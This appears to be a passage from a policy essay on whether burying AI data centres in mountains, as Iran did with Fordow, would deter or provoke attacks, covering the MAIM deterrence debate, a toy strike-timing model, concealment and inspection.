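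Keeping many copies of a model's weights is the safest arrangement against bombing, but it also increases the risk of theft, because each copy is another place to steal from. Unlike a theft of uranium, copying the weights leaves the owner with everything it had, but the owner loses its lead.

Weights are also closer to a finished product than Iran's 60% uranium, which Iran would still have to enrich further and build into a warhead. A trained model is ready to use, and one or two servers with eight modern chips each can run a copy of a trillion-parameter model. Serving millions of people or training a successor takes a large cluster. An attack would therefore slow down the owner's next model but leave the current one available.

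An unfinished training run is more like partly enriched uranium. Operators regularly save checkpoints, files that record the run's state, and restart from the last one if something breaks. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model, including the extra data needed to resume, might be 14 terabytes and take about three hours to send over the same connection. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, so Bloomberg Government's warning that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training seems exaggerated. But Meta's interruptions were mostly single faults in a working cluster. If the power stays off, the owner needs another cluster of similar size to continue, and few companies have one idle.

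A blackout is less likely to destroy a chip than a centrifuge, because a chip has no spinning rotor that can shake itself apart as it slows. The chip loses whatever was in its working memory, and if the cooling stops first, it normally shuts itself down before it burns out. Some power supplies, pumps and storage drives will fail when the operator switches everything back on, but most of the chips should work. This is a judgement based on how the hardware works, because nobody seems to have published failure rates for a cluster anywhere near a gigawatt after a sudden power cut. The strikes on Amazon's sites provide little evidence about the effects of power loss alone, because fire and water also damaged the sites.

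A long closure underground is riskier than a short blackout because, without power, a tunnel can become damp and its equipment can corrode, and a hall below the water table may flood once the pumps stop. An emergency generator should therefore power the pumps and dehumidifiers before any computing.

Even undamaged chips lose value quickly. If a $38 billion cluster lasts five to seven years, each month of closure wastes about $450 million to $630 million, or slightly less if the building outlasts the chips. The largest rival cluster may also be doubling in capacity every seven months. The owner could truck the racks to another site, which is easier than moving centrifuges, but only if a tunnel is open and the other site has hundreds of megawatts to spare.

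## Would burying AI clusters deter an attack or bring it forward?

A rival would gain little from bombing a finished cluster deep inside a mountain, so burial should deter that attack. But digging takes years and satellites can see it, so a rival that fears what the cluster will do has a reason to attack while it is still exposed. In Iran's case, that reason proved too weak to bring an early attack. Western governments watched Iran build Fordow, but the United States did not bomb it until thirteen and a half years after enrichment began there.

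### Mutual sabotage

Three months before that bombing, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

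*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would have a strong reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons that left even nuclear-armed rivals defenceless. If it lost control of its AI, its rivals would also be in danger. The paper's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and a small lead could quickly become an enormous one.

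The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training runs, much as Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges.
3. Open cyberattacks hit cooling systems or power stations.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centres, though the authors think this is probably unnecessary.
5. The rival threatens other things the owner values, or starts a wider conflict.

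Hendrycks and colleagues want states to put large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger a city. They considered burial and mostly dismissed it. An underground site, they wrote, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. The site would be hard to cool and upgrade, a rival could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and insiders could still get at it. They would prefer an understanding among states not to fortify their clusters at all.

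The estimated delay is plausible, since Fordow took about five years and the largest surface AI sites take under two. The estimated added cost looks too high for a one-gigawatt cluster, because digging would probably add less than a tenth to a cost of about $38 billion. A much larger project could reach the estimated added cost.

### Would the threat work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the think tank RAND, object that halting a project leaves its owner about as badly off as having a rival wreck it, so the threat gives the owner little reason to stop. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats some of their other objections. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither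 would know when the critical moment had come, which could result in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can help even if the project goes ahead, because the owner has to spend time and money on protection, and a threat aimed at recursion pushes developers towards less risky methods. They also say that most of the dangers RAND describes come from the race itself. That is fair about poor intelligence, which would worry governments with or without a doctrine. It is less convincing about the hair trigger, because a standing threat to attack at some unclear point adds to the other side's fears.

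Wildeford and Delaney's main worry in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also that the point at which a rival would attack is unclear. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a developer can take many small steps without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test the limit. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the opposite problem, that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years.

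In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, and a 60% chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. He puts the chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war at 60%, which makes the chance of all three about 25%. Burial affects the last step, because the United States could try to carry on by training its models in hardened underground data centres. Delaney doubts this would be quick enough, since China might catch up during construction.

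### Does a mountain calm a rival?

Mazarr recommends almost the reverse of MAIM. He wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making AI infrastructure more resilient. Both proposals draw on the Cold War, when each superpower's missiles could survive a surprise attack and neither had much to gain from launching one.

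But a missile in a silo does nothing until someone fires it, while a buried cluster keeps doing the work that the rival fears, protected by the rock. Burial may reassure the owner enough to keep it from panicking and striking first, but it does little to reassure anyone else.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why it is hard to reassure a rival. A government may sincerely promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but its leaders can change, and so can their ambitions once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest look for commitments that would be difficult or impossible to reverse, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how an AI behaves. They think such commitments could still work if the rival is uncertain how much power AI will bring, because it would then need less reassurance.

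Hendrycks and Khoja consider hardening a bad sign in itself. They write that if a state fortifies its project while refusing transparency and talks, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". The refusal is better evidence of belligerence than the fortification. The UAE, for example, is considering underground sites because Iran attacked data centres on its territory, and 20 or 30 metres of rock would be enough against Iranian missiles. A government that puts 80 metres over its chips is probably worried about American bombs, but the depth doesn't show what it intends to do with the chips.

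### When waiting costs more than striking

A simple example shows how both arguments about burial can be right. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a new cluster will give its owner dominance, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. Any strike would bring the rival a loss of 20 from retaliation and condemnation. A strike during construction has an 80% chance of stopping the project. If the rival waits, it will learn whether the threat is real and can avoid striking if it isn't. But once the cluster is finished underground, a strike has only a 10% chance of working.

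If the rival strikes now, its expected loss is 28, made up of 20 for the strike itself and 8 because the strike may fail (0.4 × 0.2 × 100). If it waits and the threat is real, a late strike would bring an expected loss of 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110. That is worse than accepting the loss of 100, so the mountain deters the late strike. But this makes the expected loss from waiting 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the rival does better by striking now.

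In general, let $p$ be the chance that the threat is real, $L$ the loss, $C$ the cost of a strike and $e$ the chance that an early strike works. If the finished cluster is too well protected to be worth attacking, striking early is cheaper when

$$C < p\,e\,L$$

Here $p\,e\,L$ is 32, so the rival strikes early if doing so costs less than 32.

| Situation | Cost of striking now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
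|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster on the surface (a late strike still works 80% of the time) | 28 | 16 | Wait |
| Buried cluster | 28 | 40 | Strike |
| Buried, but an agreement halves the chance of dominance to 20% | 24 | 20 | Wait |
| Buried, but an early strike works only 40% of the time | 44 | 40 | Wait |
| Buried, and possible nuclear retaliation raises the cost of a strike to 60 | 68 | 40 | Wait |

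The numbers are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the answer. Burial gives the rival a reason to strike early only if the threat is fairly likely, an early strike would probably succeed, and the rival could bear the punishment.

The example also assumes that the rival must either strike today or be too late. A rival that can watch the digging may be able to wait until shortly before the end and learn more first. If it then knew whether the threat was real and still had an 80% chance of success, its expected loss from waiting would again be only 16. Visible construction is therefore safer, because the rival can see how long it has left to strike. If the owner hides its progress, the rival has to guess and may strike much too soon.

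An 80% chance of stopping a half-built cluster is probably too high. The rock above a deep hall is there before tunnelling starts, so bombs can't reach the hall any more easily during construction than afterwards. They can destroy tunnel entrances, machines and power lines, but the owner can replace those. The chips are the expensive part, and a sensible owner installs them last. An attacker who wanted to do lasting damage would do best to hit the chips while they are being delivered.

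### The Iranian record

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, a surface target, soon after its fuel arrived. It did not bomb Fordow during construction, although Western intelligence was watching the site. It also did not act on Ehud Barak's "zone of immunity" argument for striking early.

In the terms of the example, Israel expected a strike to have large downsides and achieve little. The United States could wait because its chances of success were improving. It upgraded the MOP in 2013 and kept studying Fordow's ventilation shafts. The nuclear deal then reduced the threat by removing the uranium from the plant, and inspectors would probably have noticed if Iran had put it back. So for several years, negotiation achieved more at Fordow than bombing could have.

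By June 2025 most of this had changed. The deal had collapsed, Iran had a large stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, and nine days of Israeli bombing had left little threat to the American aircraft. The strike came nearly sixteen years after the plant was disclosed. The mountain had delayed an attack but not prevented one, though nobody can know whether Israel would have bombed the same plant on the surface in 2010.

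Pickaxe Mountain is a more direct test of the incentive to strike a site before it is finished. Iran has been digging there in plain view since 2020, yet the attackers did not strike the unfinished complex in June 2025 or in the 2026 campaign, perhaps because nothing inside was valuable enough to hit. President Trump's threats since July 2026 came as Iran seemed to be fitting out the interior, which is when we would expect them based on the example. Still, the record is evidence against the idea that digging alone provokes an attack.

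AI moves much faster than enrichment did. The Pentagon needed nine years to get the MOP ready, while the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre doubles about every seven months. A rival that expected a recursion within a year or two could not wait for a better bomb or a ten-year negotiation. But the contest might also be over before the cluster's owner had finished its underground site.

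### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not fire on the bombers, whereas the United States and China could each retaliate against a strike by destroying the other's cities.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for an ordinary nuclear standoff. A first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

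$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, $D$ is the damage from retaliation and $I$ is the cost of the attempt. With $I$ at 20 and $D$ at 1,000, a strike that is 95% certain to disarm the enemy needs a prize of only 74. At 50% it needs 1,040. The paper contrasts this with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It assumes that the winner would dominate completely, so a state that holds back gains no safety by doing so.

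Until someone has won such a race, however, both sides still have working missiles, and bombing a data centre does not disarm its owner. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise every warhead. Wildeford and Delaney add that serious cyberattacks also carry some nuclear risk, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to them.

Some American analysts nevertheless want the option examined. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, recommends that Washington rehearse the decision so that it learns when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes has also raised the possibility of preventive strikes on the data centres involved.

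Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that firing missiles at data centres seemed beyond the pale. Iran has since done it, and Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, also describes attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine. Russia's nuclear weapons evidently did not protect its data centres once it was at war. Iran may go further. Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, reports that Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, told CNN in an interview broadcast on 30 November that Iran would also target AI data centres if Trump restarted the war. But Rezaei was threatening American wealth and said nothing about stopping a superintelligence. Attacks like these are a good reason to protect a cluster in the Gulf, but poor evidence that China or the United States would bomb the other's clusters in peacetime.

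Between nuclear powers, the lower steps of the MAIM ladder are far more likely than bombing, and burial does little to stop them. If the United States or China buried a cluster, the other would probably respond with more hacking, bribed contractors and tampered equipment. Construction offers many chances to get those contractors and that equipment inside.

### Could an owner hide a cluster?

The owner of a gigawatt cluster could hardly keep its existence secret. The cluster would use more power than San Diego does on average, so it would need a large grid connection or its own power station.

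Heat is just as revealing. If the cooling water left the mountain 10 degrees warmer than it came in, it would warm a river carrying 480 cubic metres a second by about half a degree after mixing. Close to the outlet the difference would be nearly 10 degrees, enough for an infrared satellite to detect. Releasing the water deep in a fjord would hide the heat better, but using cooling towers wouldn't hide it at all.

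A new cavern might require digging out 2 to 3 million cubic metres of rock, which would expand to roughly 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres once broken. Removing it would take 200,000 to 300,000 loads in a truck that carries 15 cubic metres, or about 180 to 270 loads a day over three years. An owner could disguise the work as a hydroelectric scheme, or avoid most of it by using an old mine.

The cluster would also need over half a million chips. Their makers know who bought them, but a government could order the chips for a declared surface site and move them later, or take them from a domestic factory.

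Western intelligence found Fordow before it started up, although its centrifuges would never draw more than a few hundred kilowatts. It should have less trouble finding an AI cluster that uses thousands of times as much power. Smaller sites are harder to find, as the IAEA's failure to locate Iran's newest enrichment plant shows. A 10-megawatt cluster would need only about a quarter of a cubic metre of cooling water a second and a hundredth of the digging that the larger cluster would, so a country could hide it in a working mine.

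Ten megawatts is far too little to train the largest models of 2026, but this may not always matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually allow work beyond today's frontier without big data centres. It also warns that if a state hides its projects, a rival may fire missiles at the wrong data centre and risk nuclear escalation.

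Rivals can find a cluster without knowing what it is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on rivals tracking each other's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's authors admit. Burial makes it only slightly harder, because an ordinary roof hides the computation just as well. Burial mainly hides deliveries, new halls and the damage after an attack.

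### Inspecting a mountain

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, criticises Washington and Beijing for treating AI like a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and the contest as one over industrial capacity. Inspectors can count chips, but finding out what the chips have been used for is much harder. At Fordow, inspectors found uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, but chips leave no comparable residue to show what they have computed. Hendrycks and Khoja put some hope in technology that verifies where chips are, and in AI systems that help with inspections.

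Putting a cluster inside a mountain would make its racks easier for inspectors to count, because every rack has to come in through a few tunnels. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for the same reason. Dispersal would make counting harder, because inspectors would have to watch the doors of every site in a network like the one described in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

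But inspectors at the entrance can't know whether there is another hall behind a wall or a second way in. They need to see the plans early and have access during the digging. Iran preferred a rule that required it to give notice only 180 days before uranium arrived at a plant. A similar rule in an AI agreement would let an owner finish the halls before inspectors saw them.

The same plans would show an attacker where the shafts and water tunnels run. Iran already cites security as a reason to keep inspectors out of its bombed sites. A government that buried its cluster because it feared attack would have a strong motive to refuse inspectors too, and its refusal would alarm rivals more than the digging had.

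Burial also weakens enforcement, because an owner that breaks the agreement can expel the inspectors and keep operating underground. The 2015 deal let Iran keep the halls at Fordow, and Iran was enriching there again less than four years after the deal took effect. A stricter AI agreement could ban large underground clusters and allow each side a few megawatts underground for essential services. Governments would have to leave their most valuable computers exposed, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, and many would refuse without reliable inspections.

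The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Neither country is known to have built a gigawatt cluster underground, so a limit on burying clusters would be easier to agree on now than after one of them had started digging.
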